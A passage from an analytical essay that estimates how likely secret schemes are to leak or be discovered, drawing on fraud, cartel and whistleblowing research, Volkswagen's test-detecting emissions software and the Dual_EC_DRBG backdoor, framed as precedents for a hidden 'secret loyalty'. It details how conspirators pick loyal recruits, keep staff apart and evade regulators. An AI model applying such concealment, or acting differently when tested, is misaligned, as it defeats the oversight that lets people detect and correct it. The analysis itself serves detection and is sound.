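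The effect of seniority on reporting is unclear. Gallup found that 55% of managers and leaders who knew of unethical behaviour had reported it, against 39% of other employees. But the *Global Integrity Report*, a survey by the accounting firm EY, found that 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, against 19% of employees. EY's figure is the more worrying one for a secret held at the top of a company, but the two results are compatible if board members learn about more misconduct, because EY's percentages include people who had no concerns to report.

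### Who revealed 216 corporate frauds

Records of real frauds avoid the problem of self-report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) examined all 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought each one to light.

Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5% and financial analysts 13.8%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's main regulator of financial markets, revealed 6.6%.

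Employees revealed 17% of the frauds in this study, more than the SEC did, and people often cite it as evidence that insiders expose fraud. Someone other than an employee revealed the other 83%, even though employees were usually in the best position to know. In the simple model's terms, outside discovery, d, ended more of these secrets than employee leaks did. The 17% may be somewhat low, because analysts and journalists who expose fraud sometimes have help from insiders.

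The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, collects a different kind of case, in which employees or managers defraud their own employer. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 such cases. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases.

That is a low share for frauds in which the employer is the victim. Employees who report a thieving colleague are helping the company and can expect management to be grateful, unlike those who accuse their employer of fraud. Customers, suppliers and other outsiders provided about a third of the tips.

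A secret can also be discovered inside an organisation without becoming widely known. Victims referred 54% of ACFE's cases to law enforcement, but the media were alerted in only 1%. Some of the organisations that did not go to the police said they feared bad publicity.

### Rewards and retaliation

Potential whistleblowers have something to gain and a great deal to lose, and governments can change both. The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the 216 cases, employees revealed 41% of the health care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries.

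Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For instance, many clerks handle fraudulent bills. But the difference in reporting is large, and the other possible motives look weaker. Dyck and colleagues found that a good reputation was generally a weak incentive to reveal fraud, except for journalists in big cases. In a 2007 draft, they also found that the rewards did not increase frivolous lawsuits.

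The same study suggests why employees might want to be paid for reporting fraud. In 82% of the cases where an employee exposed a fraud at a large company and was publicly named, the employee claimed to have been fired, pushed into resigning or given significantly different duties.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) measured the effect of retaliation more directly. They could not observe how much employees feared losing their jobs, so they used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so the additional complaints were not all baseless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

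This evidence is among the best in the field because the benefits changed for reasons that had little to do with any one workplace. It also concerns reports to an outside authority. Its limitation is that safety complaints are routine and a regulator already exists to receive them. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate their tips.

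Conspirators can use the same incentives to keep people quiet. If a modest increase in unemployment benefits makes people more willing to talk, a high salary or a large bonus that they would lose if fired should make them less willing. A small group can afford to pay each member far more than a large one.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in California in 2003 and claimed its technology could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. But the company's own device handled only a small share of the tests, often unreliably, and the laboratory ran most of them on ordinary commercial machines. Theranos began selling tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in October 2015.

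At its peak the company had about 800 staff, all of them participants. Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, kept departments apart and discouraged them from sharing information, so most staff never saw how the tests performed. Nobody has counted how many people knew of the wrongdoing. If they were mainly the people who worked in or near the laboratory, 50 to 150 is a reasonable guess.

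One of them was Tyler Shultz, a recent graduate and the grandson of George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board. He saw colleagues discard inconvenient results and the device fail its quality checks. He raised this with Holmes, and in March 2014 he wrote to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name. The next month he emailed his concerns to Holmes. He resigned after Balwani replied contemptuously, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

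Erika Cheung, who worked in the same laboratory, also complained to her superiors and resigned within days of Shultz. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, objected repeatedly and left later that year. In 2015 all three spoke to John Carreyrou, the *Journal* reporter who broke the story.

Theranos's lawyers tried to stop Shultz and Cheung. The lawyers surprised Shultz with legal papers at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees when he refused to sign what the company wanted. Cheung received a letter threatening to sue her, sent to a temporary address she had given to almost nobody. She still wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived that month.

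Over two years, three of the 50 to 150 people who knew of the wrongdoing reported it to an outsider, which gives a p of between 1 in 30 and 1 in 100 a year. Even the lower figure is more than 2,000 times Grimes's best case. Yet most of the people who knew did not report it. For his later book about the company, Carreyrou interviewed more than 60 former employees, many of whom had seen serious problems and left quietly.

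### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Its 36 authors finished in January 1969. The study ran to about 7,000 pages, and the Pentagon made only 15 copies. It showed that several presidents had misled the public about the war.

Daniel Ellsberg had written part of the study and could read a copy at RAND. In October 1969 he began photocopying it with Anthony Russo, a former colleague. Before going to the press, he gave parts of it to William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who asked the Pentagon to release it. The Pentagon refused, and Fulbright did not publish what he had. Senator George McGovern also declined to make the study public. In March 1971 Ellsberg gave most of it to Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times*, which published its first article on 13 June.

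The authors, their supervisors and the officials who read the 15 copies probably numbered between 50 and 100. One of them leaked the study in the two and a half years after it was finished, so p was between 1 in 125 and 1 in 250 a year. Some of the others were also unhappy with the war. Morton Halperin, who had overseen the study, resigned as a government adviser in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia, but he did not leak the study.

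Ellsberg risked far more than the Theranos whistleblowers did. Prosecutors charged him with offences carrying up to 115 years in prison, but the judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. The greater risk may be one reason p was lower than at Theranos, though two cases are too few to tell.

Both of these secrets were far leakier than Bletchley Park's, where p was probably below 1 in 30,000 if 3,000 people knew the secret. This supports the idea that people are much less willing to protect a secret they think is wrong. But the gap is exaggerated, because Bletchley is famous for keeping its secret and the other two are famous for failing to. A fair comparison would include wrongdoing that 50 people knew about and nobody reported.

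### From knowers to outside reports

Shultz and Ellsberg each noticed what was happening, judged it wrong, objected to someone inside the system and then went to an outsider. People can drop out at any of these steps, which is why only one or two people may expose wrongdoing that many know about.

Suppose that 100 people work close enough to a wrongful project to discover it, and half of them do. If 60% of those 50 judge it wrong, that leaves 30. If 40% of the 30 complain inside the organisation, as in Gallup's survey, 12 complain and 18 say nothing. If 10% of the 12 and 2% of the 18 later report it outside the organisation, the expected number of outside reports is 1.2 + 0.36, or about 1.6.

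Each person who knows therefore has a 3% chance of reporting to an outsider over the life of the project. If the project lasts five years, that is about a 1 in 160 chance each year, which is close to the Pentagon Papers estimate. Apart from the Gallup figure, these rates are guesses, so the agreement proves little. But the example shows that a 43% reporting rate in a survey is compatible with very few reports to outsiders.

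Researchers have studied whether people notice wrongdoing less than any other step towards reporting it. The experimenter told every student about the hallucinations, and surveys of reporting cover only people who already know of misconduct. Most participants in a covert project may never notice anything wrong. Shultz and Cheung noticed the failures at Theranos because their job was to run the tests, while someone in the marketing department could have worked there for years without suspecting anything. Compartmentalisation works by keeping participants from noticing wrongdoing, so they never have to decide whether to report it.

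The effect of an internal complaint depends on who receives it. Half of the employees in Gallup's survey who reported something went to their manager first, and in ACFE's cases people who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. If that person belongs to the conspiracy, the complaint warns the conspirators, who can then dismiss, threaten or promote the person who made it. A complaint that reaches an honest director or lawyer has the same effect as a leak. A small group that controls the usual reporting lines is therefore much safer than one would expect from its size.

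### Choosing people who will not object

The calculation so far has treated the people who know the secret as ordinary employees. But conspirators can choose many of the people they tell, and they will prefer those who are unlikely to object. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, so the obvious recruits are people who value loyalty over fairness.

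The next table compares ordinary people who know about the project with a hypothetical group of loyal recruits, who are less likely to think the project is wrong and less likely to act if they do.

| | Ordinary knowers | Loyal recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the project wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Complain inside, if they judge it wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Go outside after complaining | 10% | 5% |
| Go outside without complaining | 2% | 1% |
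| Chance that one knower reports outside | 3.1% | 0.36% |
| Chance of at least one outside report among 50 | 80% | 17% |
| Chance of at least one outside report among 10 | 27% | 3.5% |

No rate falls by more than two-thirds, but the reductions multiply, so the chance that any one person reports falls by almost nine-tenths. A report is therefore less likely to come from a group of fifty loyal recruits than from a group of ten ordinary people who know of the wrongdoing.

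It is unclear whether anyone can select people this well. The 2012 experiment found no significant difference in personality between the students who obeyed, refused and reported. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a larger version with 600 Italian students and found that those who scored higher on a questionnaire about submission to authority were less likely to refuse. By their statistical model, about 20% of students with an average score would refuse to write the message, compared with about 10% of those scoring two standard deviations above average. Only a few per cent of people score that high, so a recruiter would have to turn away nearly every candidate to halve the refusal rate. The larger experiment also did not measure reporting.

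The students' surroundings had a stronger effect than their personalities. When they faced the experimenter alone, 21% refused, compared with 76% when two actors posing as students objected aloud. When the experimenter only mentioned that others had refused, the rate was 26%, too close to 21% to count as a real difference. One open dissenter in a project may therefore be much more dangerous to it than a rumour of dissent elsewhere, which gives conspirators good reason to keep their recruits apart.

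In another version of the experiment, the experimenter told the students that anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings, and 59% refused. The meetings made the task inconvenient but did not change the harm to other people.

Recruiting is risky because anyone who refuses still learns about the project. Suppose conspirators need five helpers and approach people who behave like the Dutch students, of whom 77% agreed, 14% refused quietly and 9% reported the approach. The chance of recruiting five before anyone reports them is 56%. If careful selection raised the share who agree to 90% and cut the share who report to 2%, the chance would be 90%. When John Walker tried to recruit his daughter Laura, she refused but did not report him at the time.

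Loyalty can also work against conspirators. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe a 2005 review which found that whistleblowers tended to be more satisfied with their jobs, and better at them, than people who stayed silent. Each result rests on at most six studies, but the findings suggest that people devoted to an organisation may report wrongdoing to protect it. Conspirators inside a company would need recruits loyal to them personally, and a good employment record does not identify such people.

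## How many secret schemes are never discovered

Theranos and the Pentagon Papers gave values of p between 1 in 30 and 1 in 250 a year. Both secrets came out, and rates based only on secrets that came out are probably too high because of selection bias. The size of the error depends on how many schemes are never discovered, which economists have tried to estimate for corporate fraud and price-fixing.

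### How exposed schemes mislead

Suppose 1,000 secret schemes begin in the same year. Ten people know about each scheme, and it ends after ten years unless one of them exposes it first. Outsiders never discover any of the schemes. In 500 leaky schemes, each person has a 2% chance of exposing the secret in a given year. In the other 500, the tight schemes, the chance is 0.1%. After ten years, a researcher collects every scheme that was exposed and tries to estimate p, the chance that a person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year.

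| | Leaky schemes | Tight schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number started | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True p | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Exposed within ten years | 434 | 48 | 482 |
| Average years until exposure | 3.9 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| p worked out from those years | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Nine-tenths of the exposed schemes are leaky, so the researcher mostly studies careless people. If the researcher could measure p exactly for each exposed scheme, the average would be 1.8%. Estimating p from how long the secrets lasted, as Grimes did, gives 2.8%, nearly three times the true average across all schemes.

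The error is worst for the tight schemes. The 48 that were exposed lasted 5.4 years on average, which suggests a p of 2%, twenty times the true value. The researcher doesn't know about the other 452, which stayed secret to the end.

### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

To count hidden frauds, researchers need an event that exposes them however well the culprits hid them. The collapse of Arthur Andersen came close to being such an event. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of the country's large public companies, including Enron, a Texan energy company that had used partnerships to make its finances look healthier than they were. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged that the SEC was making inquiries, and by December it was bankrupt. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned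 the conviction unanimously, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

Arthur Andersen's former clients all needed new auditors, and those auditors were wary of taking on another Enron. Short sellers and journalists were looking for another scandal, and the companies' own directors wanted to clear themselves of suspicion. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) treated this as a natural experiment, comparing 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. It counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the culprits could not have anticipated the extra scrutiny.

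Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, and s the share of frauds that normally come to light. Among the other companies, the rate of discovered fraud is f × s. If the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the rate there is simply f. Dividing one by the other leaves s:

s = rate of discovered fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

Auditors exposed 21 frauds, about 14 at the other companies (0.58% of them) and 7 at the former Andersen clients (1.98%), which gives an s of 0.29. Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, were more common. Excluding clerical errors, about 4.9% of the other companies and 14.4% of the former Andersen clients made one, which gives an s of 0.34. Dyck and colleagues pooled the two measures and got 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which implies that about two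 frauds in three stay hidden.

Broader measures gave higher shares, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions. Dyck and colleagues give these measures less weight because a new auditor would miss many of the frauds that lead to lawsuits. For instance, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that it was fixing prices with Christie's, although nothing in its accounts was false.

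### How far to trust the estimate of one third

The calculation would fail if Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this for 1998 to 2000, either in frauds that later came out or in accounting patterns that tend to predict fraud. They also repeated the comparison for frauds discovered between 2004 and 2006, when the special attention should have faded. The ratios for the three measures they could still use were 0.98, 1.12 and 0.63, none statistically distinguishable from 1.

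The later comparison also suggests that the scrutiny did more than bring forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If that were all it did, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find after 2003 than other companies, but they had about as many.

The formula assumes that the scrutiny uncovered every fraud, which is almost certainly false. By one estimate, a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to the new firm with them. But this error can only make s too high. If the scrutiny found 60% of the frauds, for example, the share that normally comes to light would be 0.6 × 0.33, or 20%.

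The small number of cases is a more serious problem. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, s for auditor-detected fraud rose from 0.29 to 0.59 and was no longer significantly different from 1. There are far more restatements, but many may correct honest misreadings of the rules, which involve no secret. On the restatement measure, 41% of large companies misreport their finances in an average year, which is hard to believe as a rate of deliberate fraud.

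Other estimates vary widely. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one quarter of frauds come to light. The 2023 paper cites a statistical model by Zakolyukina (2018) in which only 6% of accounting manipulation comes to light. One third is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence also fits a much lower one.

Selection bias cannot explain why frauds seem so much leakier than Grimes's formula assumes, even at the lowest of these figures. If a third of frauds come out, and the hidden ones last as long and have as many knowers, then counting the hidden ones divides p by about three. The Theranos range of 1 in 30 to 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 90 to 1 in 300, or roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,700 with the 6% figure. Getting from 1 in 100 to Grimes's best case of about 1 in 250,000 would take about 2,400 hidden frauds for every exposed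 one. For the 216 exposed frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied in 2010, this would mean half a million hidden ones at a few thousand large companies.

### How long cartels last

Research on price-fixing cartels gives a yearly rate of indictment, which is closer to what the simple model needs. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that the American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given cartel in a given year. They assumed that cartels form at random and end at a constant rate, so that rate equals one divided by the average cartel's life in years. If convicted cartels lasted six years on average, the rate is one sixth, and the chance of ending in a given year is about 15%.

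Other economists have since applied the method elsewhere. A 2008 study put the figure for the European Union at about 13%, and *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) put it at 10.7%. The newest estimate, from *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), is 25% for Peru, with a range of 18% to 31%. The 44 Peruvian cartels in the sample lasted only 3.5 years on average, and the method gives a high rate whenever cartels are short-lived, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Peru is better at catching them.

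Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed that economists had been misreading these numbers. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it, its members cheat each other, or the market changes. Economists can use the lifespans of convicted cartels to estimate how often cartels end, but not why. If c is the yearly chance of collapse and q the yearly chance of discovery, a cartel survives the year with probability (1 − c)(1 − q). Many combinations of c and q give the same survival rate, as this example shows for a rate of 85%.

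| | Cartels that never collapse | Cartels that often collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse | 0% | 14% |
| Yearly chance of discovery | 15% | 1.2% |
| Average life of all cartels | 6.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Average life of discovered cartels | 6.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Share never discovered | 0% | 92% |

If a cartel is no easier to discover in the year it collapses, as the example assumes, an economist who saw only the discovered cartels could not tell which column they came from. The 15% figure is therefore an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery, and it cannot be used to estimate how many cartels escape discovery. Harrington and Wei cite a brief to an American appeals court that used these studies to argue that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. They add that one of the two had previously misread the 15% figure himself.

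Legal cartels offer a rough way to separate collapse from discovery as causes of a cartel's end, because they were not secret. Harrington and Wei mention a study of registered Finnish cartels between 1951 and 1990, which found that only 4% ended each year. They estimate that 17% of illegal American cartels ended each year. If the American cartels had collapsed as rarely as the Finnish ones, their yearly chance of discovery would have been about 14%, and the authorities would eventually have caught four in five. Both figures are probably too high. Illegal agreements should break down more often than legal ones, because their members have no contract to enforce and worry about prison.

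Harrington and Wei also asked whether discovered cartels last about as long as cartels in general. If cartels differ only in how easy they are to discover, the discovered ones will be shorter-lived than average, because too many of them will be the easily discovered kind. If cartels differ only in how easily they collapse, the discovered ones will be longer-lived, because fragile cartels disappear before anyone finds them. In data on 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The average lifespan of discovered cartels was at most about 10% longer or 15% shorter than the average for all cartels.

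This is reassuring about lifespans, but less so about schemes that are nearly impossible to find. Harrington and Wei assumed that the average yearly chance of discovery lay between 2.5% and 20%, and that it varied smoothly from one cartel to another. A separate group of almost undetectable cartels would have added hardly any cases to the data, so the model was unlikely to reveal it.

Cartels seem to differ in how easy they are to find. Galano and García Oré found a yearly rate of 26% for cartels that the Peruvian authority had rated easy to detect and 14% for the rest. In the whole sample, the chance of ending also appeared to fall as a cartel aged, although with 44 cases this could be luck. This pattern would follow from Ross's argument about old secrets, but it would also follow from some groups leaking more than others, because those groups would drop out first.

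### Counting cartels like fish

*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) studied companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels. It used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish and find marks on 10. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish and the first catch took about 20% of them.

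Companies start and stop colluding, so Ormosi used a version of the method for populations that change. It relies on companies that the Commission caught more than once. The Dutch chemicals company Akzo, for example, appears in the data for 1997, 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2002, so the method treats it as still available to catch in 2001, when the Commission missed it. If the Commission caught 40 companies both before and after a certain year, and 6 of those 40 in the year itself, its chance of catching a company that year was about 6 in 40, or 15%.

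The full calculation also uses companies that the Commission never caught again. It assigns a probability to every possible record. If a company has an 80% chance of remaining catchable from one year to the next and a 15% chance of being caught in any year, then after a first capture, the chance that the Commission misses it the next year and catches it the year after is

0.8 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.08

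A computer then looks for the chances of capture that make the actual records most likely. Ormosi's records covered 110 cases and 492 companies between 1985 and 2005, and the Commission caught 94 of those companies more than once. The estimated chance of capture was below 20% in most years and averaged about 10%. It varied widely, at 43% in 1992 and zero in seven other years, because so few companies were repeat offenders. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 companies and to 2009, and García-Verdugo and colleagues summarise the result as usually between 10% and 20%.

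Based on this, Ormosi claims in the abstract that the authorities discover less than one-fifth of all cartels. But the estimates are yearly. A company with a 15% chance of being caught each year has a 62% chance of being caught if it colludes for six years.

The method also covers only companies that the Commission has caught at least once, so the true rate for all colluding companies is probably lower. After a first capture, only 29% of companies remained catchable into the following year, compared with 88% a year after that. The other 71% may have given up price-fixing or become better at hiding it, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

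Davies and Ormosi estimated how much money cartels cost their customers, using computer simulations to allow for differences between detected and undetected cartels. Even on cautious assumptions, undetected cartels did at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total harm. This is close to the one-third figure for corporate fraud, but the match may be a coincidence, since that figure is a share of the number of frauds, not of the money lost.

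### From a group's rate to one person's

To convert a yearly rate for a whole cartel into a rate per person, we need the number of people who knew about the cartel. Ormosi's data include about six companies per case, so if two or three people at each company knew, a typical cartel had around 15 people who knew. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has counted these people, and they may also include secretaries, salespeople and spouses.

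If the cartel has a 15% chance of exposure each year and all of it comes from knowers talking, then (1 − p)^15 = 0.85. Solving this gives

p = 1 − 0.85^(1/15) = 0.011

or about 1% a year for each person. That is close to the values for Theranos and the Pentagon Papers, but it depends on treating every cartel that ended as one that leaked.

Many cartels end in other ways. A leak exposed the lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive, when an executive at Archer Daniels Midland told the FBI and helped it film the meetings. An outsider, the Swiss company Clariant, discovered the cartel in monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical, when it found the evidence after buying one member's business. Other cartels fell apart before investigators found them.

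The next table gives p for three group sizes and three guesses about how often a leak exposes a cartel.

| Yearly chance that a leak exposes the cartel | 5 knowers | 15 knowers | 50 knowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (every ending is a leak) | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.32% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.34% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The highest value in the table is 160 times the lowest, and the middle of the table is more plausible than the top row. If leaks ended 17% of cartels, the same share of corporate frauds that employees ended, p for 15 knowers would be about 1 in 540. Even the lowest value in the table is about 50 times Grimes's best case.

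A single p also fits cartels badly because a few people often decide for the whole company to confess. Many countries offer leniency to the first company that reports a cartel, so directors who fear that a rival will report first may hand over everything after one meeting with their lawyers. A small group inside one company has no such rival, so a rate taken from cartels may overstate how often its members would talk.

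### Schemes that nobody looked for

All these corrections depend on someone looking for a known kind of wrongdoing. Andersen's successors knew what false accounts looked like, and the European Commission knew how price-fixing worked. The corrections therefore omit any kind of scheme that no investigator has thought of.

One such scheme was going on at many American companies while the new auditors were checking Andersen's old clients. Companies often pay executives in stock options, which let them buy shares at the price on the day of the award. Some companies backdated the awards, pretending to have made them on an earlier day when the price had been low. According to Dyck and colleagues, nobody outside understood this practice until a finance researcher, Erik Lie, published a statistical study of award dates in 2005. A later study estimated that at 12% of public companies, chief executives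 or directors had received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. That is more than 600 of the about 5,200 public companies in the United States.

Backdating needed several people at each company, such as the executive who benefited and whoever prepared the paperwork. Some of them may have thought it was harmless and so had less reason to report it than the staff at Theranos did. Still, small groups at hundreds of companies kept the same kind of secret for years, and it came out because an outsider analysed public data. A 2003 study of exposed frauds would have missed all of these cases.

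Classified secrets are even harder to count, because no outside auditor can demand to see them. Historians know about two unrepresentative groups of state secrets: those that leaked, which make governments look careless, and those that officials chose to declassify, such as the details of Corona, which make governments look discreet. For a fair estimate, historians would need a complete list of a government's secrets from some past year, so that they could count how many had leaked. Officials do not release files in that way, and some of the most damaging files no longer exist. In 1973 CIA director Richard Helms ordered the destruction of the records of MKUltra, a programme of mind-control experiments on people who often did not know they were subjects. Investigators could reconstruct part of the programme only because the agency had stored some financial papers in a different building.

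## Products secretly altered against their users

Erik Lie could expose backdated stock options without talking to anyone who had awarded them, because the award dates were public. Secretly altering a product carries a similar risk, since every customer receives a copy of the evidence. Altered products are also the nearest precedents for a secret loyalty, because a few people know that the product does something its users would object to, while everyone else sells, repairs or relies on it in good faith.

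### Volkswagen's test mode

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised they could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still build a car that enough people would buy, so they had engineers write software to cheat on the official test. Volkswagen admitted this in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

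American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following published speed patterns. When the software detected one of these patterns, it ran the emissions controls properly. The rest of the time it cut them back, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

Several engineers objected to the software, an idea borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that it was "pure" cheating and that they could not use it in that form. That autumn some junior engineers took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who decided in November to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Engineers argued over the project again in 2007, and around 2013 they raised concerns about a plan to extend the software. Each time they complained to someone who was already part of the scheme or then joined it.

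IAV, a Berlin engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned, also helped to design the software. According to IAV's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, one of its managers understood the software's purpose by 2008 at the latest and told staff to carry on. The secret lasted for years, perhaps because IAV depended on Volkswagen, its largest customer, although Dentith and Orr suspected that a secret spanning several organisations would be harder to manage.

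Maintaining the software also meant telling more people about it. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. To explain the problem, they had to tell two more supervisors what the software did, and both supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at recognizing tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns the wheel when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold and told their owners it was an improvement.

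Nobody has published a count of the people who knew. The statement of facts describes six supervisors and an unstated number of engineers. It also describes about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi who deleted files in 2015 after hearing that a company lawyer had recommended it. That figure may include people who knew little and leave out people who knew a great deal but deleted nothing. Volkswagen also had an interest in the statement's content, which draws heavily on an investigation the company commissioned, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. The statement contains no accusations against members of the management board. American prosecutors later charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who has denied wrongdoing.

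A guess that 50 to 150 people knew is enough to set a rough upper limit on p, as with Bletchley Park. No public record shows any of them telling a regulator or a reporter between November 2006 and the summer of 2015. If 50 people knew on average, they kept quiet for about 440 person-years, which would be unlikely if p were above 1 in 150. If 150 knew, the limit is about 1 in 440. These people were therefore no more likely to talk than those who knew about the Pentagon Papers, and possibly less likely.

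### Three cars on an open road

The scheme failed because someone measured the cars' emissions outside a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. The ICCT expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe, so it wasn't looking for fraud.

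Two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, passed the laboratory test on rollers but emitted up to about 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Because an odd measurement can have many causes, employees were able to give regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, for more than a year.

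The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, kept testing and asked increasingly specific questions. It could force an answer because Volkswagen could not sell its 2016 models without official approval. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions for a meeting with the board and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. A supervisor formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the Environmental Protection Agency announced it on 18 September.

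An insider confirmed the secret only after outsiders had found the symptom and spent 17 months asking about it, so this case is best counted as outside discovery. Like the Watergate conspirators, the employee began talking once an investigation had made silence dangerous.

The admission left out a separate cheat in Audi's larger engines. In March 2015 Audi had told the California regulator that these engines did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved them the next day. When the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in November, the company denied it, but Audi admitted it 17 days later. Audi admitted to further hidden functions in 2016.

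About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 585,000 on American roads. In late 2015 a German programmer, Felix Domke, extracted it from his own Volkswagen and found the part that recognised the emissions test. Any owner with his skills could have done the same years earlier. Researchers at the European Commission had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but the finding covered many makes and did not lead anyone to the software. The number of users was a poor predictor of how soon someone would discover the secret, because hardly any of them made a measurement that could reveal it.

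German courts took much longer to decide who was responsible. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud, as Connor reported in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025). The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the head of drive train electronics two years and seven months, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. Automobilwoche, a German trade paper, reported that the verdicts were not yet final and that the four considered themselves scapegoats. If they are right, a decade of investigation has not established how high in the company people knew about the cheating.

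### A random-number generator with room for a second key

Encryption relies on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four approved methods for generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others, and cryptographers had already found small flaws in its output, so they wondered why anyone would use it.

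The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. NIST published the points without explaining where they came from. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a short conference talk that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number e that links them, so that P = eQ.

At each step the generator holds a hidden number s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce the next hidden number. An eavesdropper who sees enough output can work back to sQ. Anyone who also has e can then calculate

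e × sQ = s × eQ = sP

which gives the next hidden number and therefore all the later output. Shumow and Ferguson needed only about 32 bytes, less than the length of this sentence.

They did not accuse the NSA of having e, and they could not check, because no known computer could work out e from P and Q. Their analysis proved that a back door was possible and suggested that a careful designer would have ruled one out, but the design could still have had an innocent explanation.

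Some people involved in writing the standard had noticed the problem earlier. In 2004 a NIST employee asked a contractor where Q came from. The contractor replied by email that Q was in essence a public key matching some random private key, that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. The email became public only about ten years later. In 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a patent application. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many people there knew the full story.

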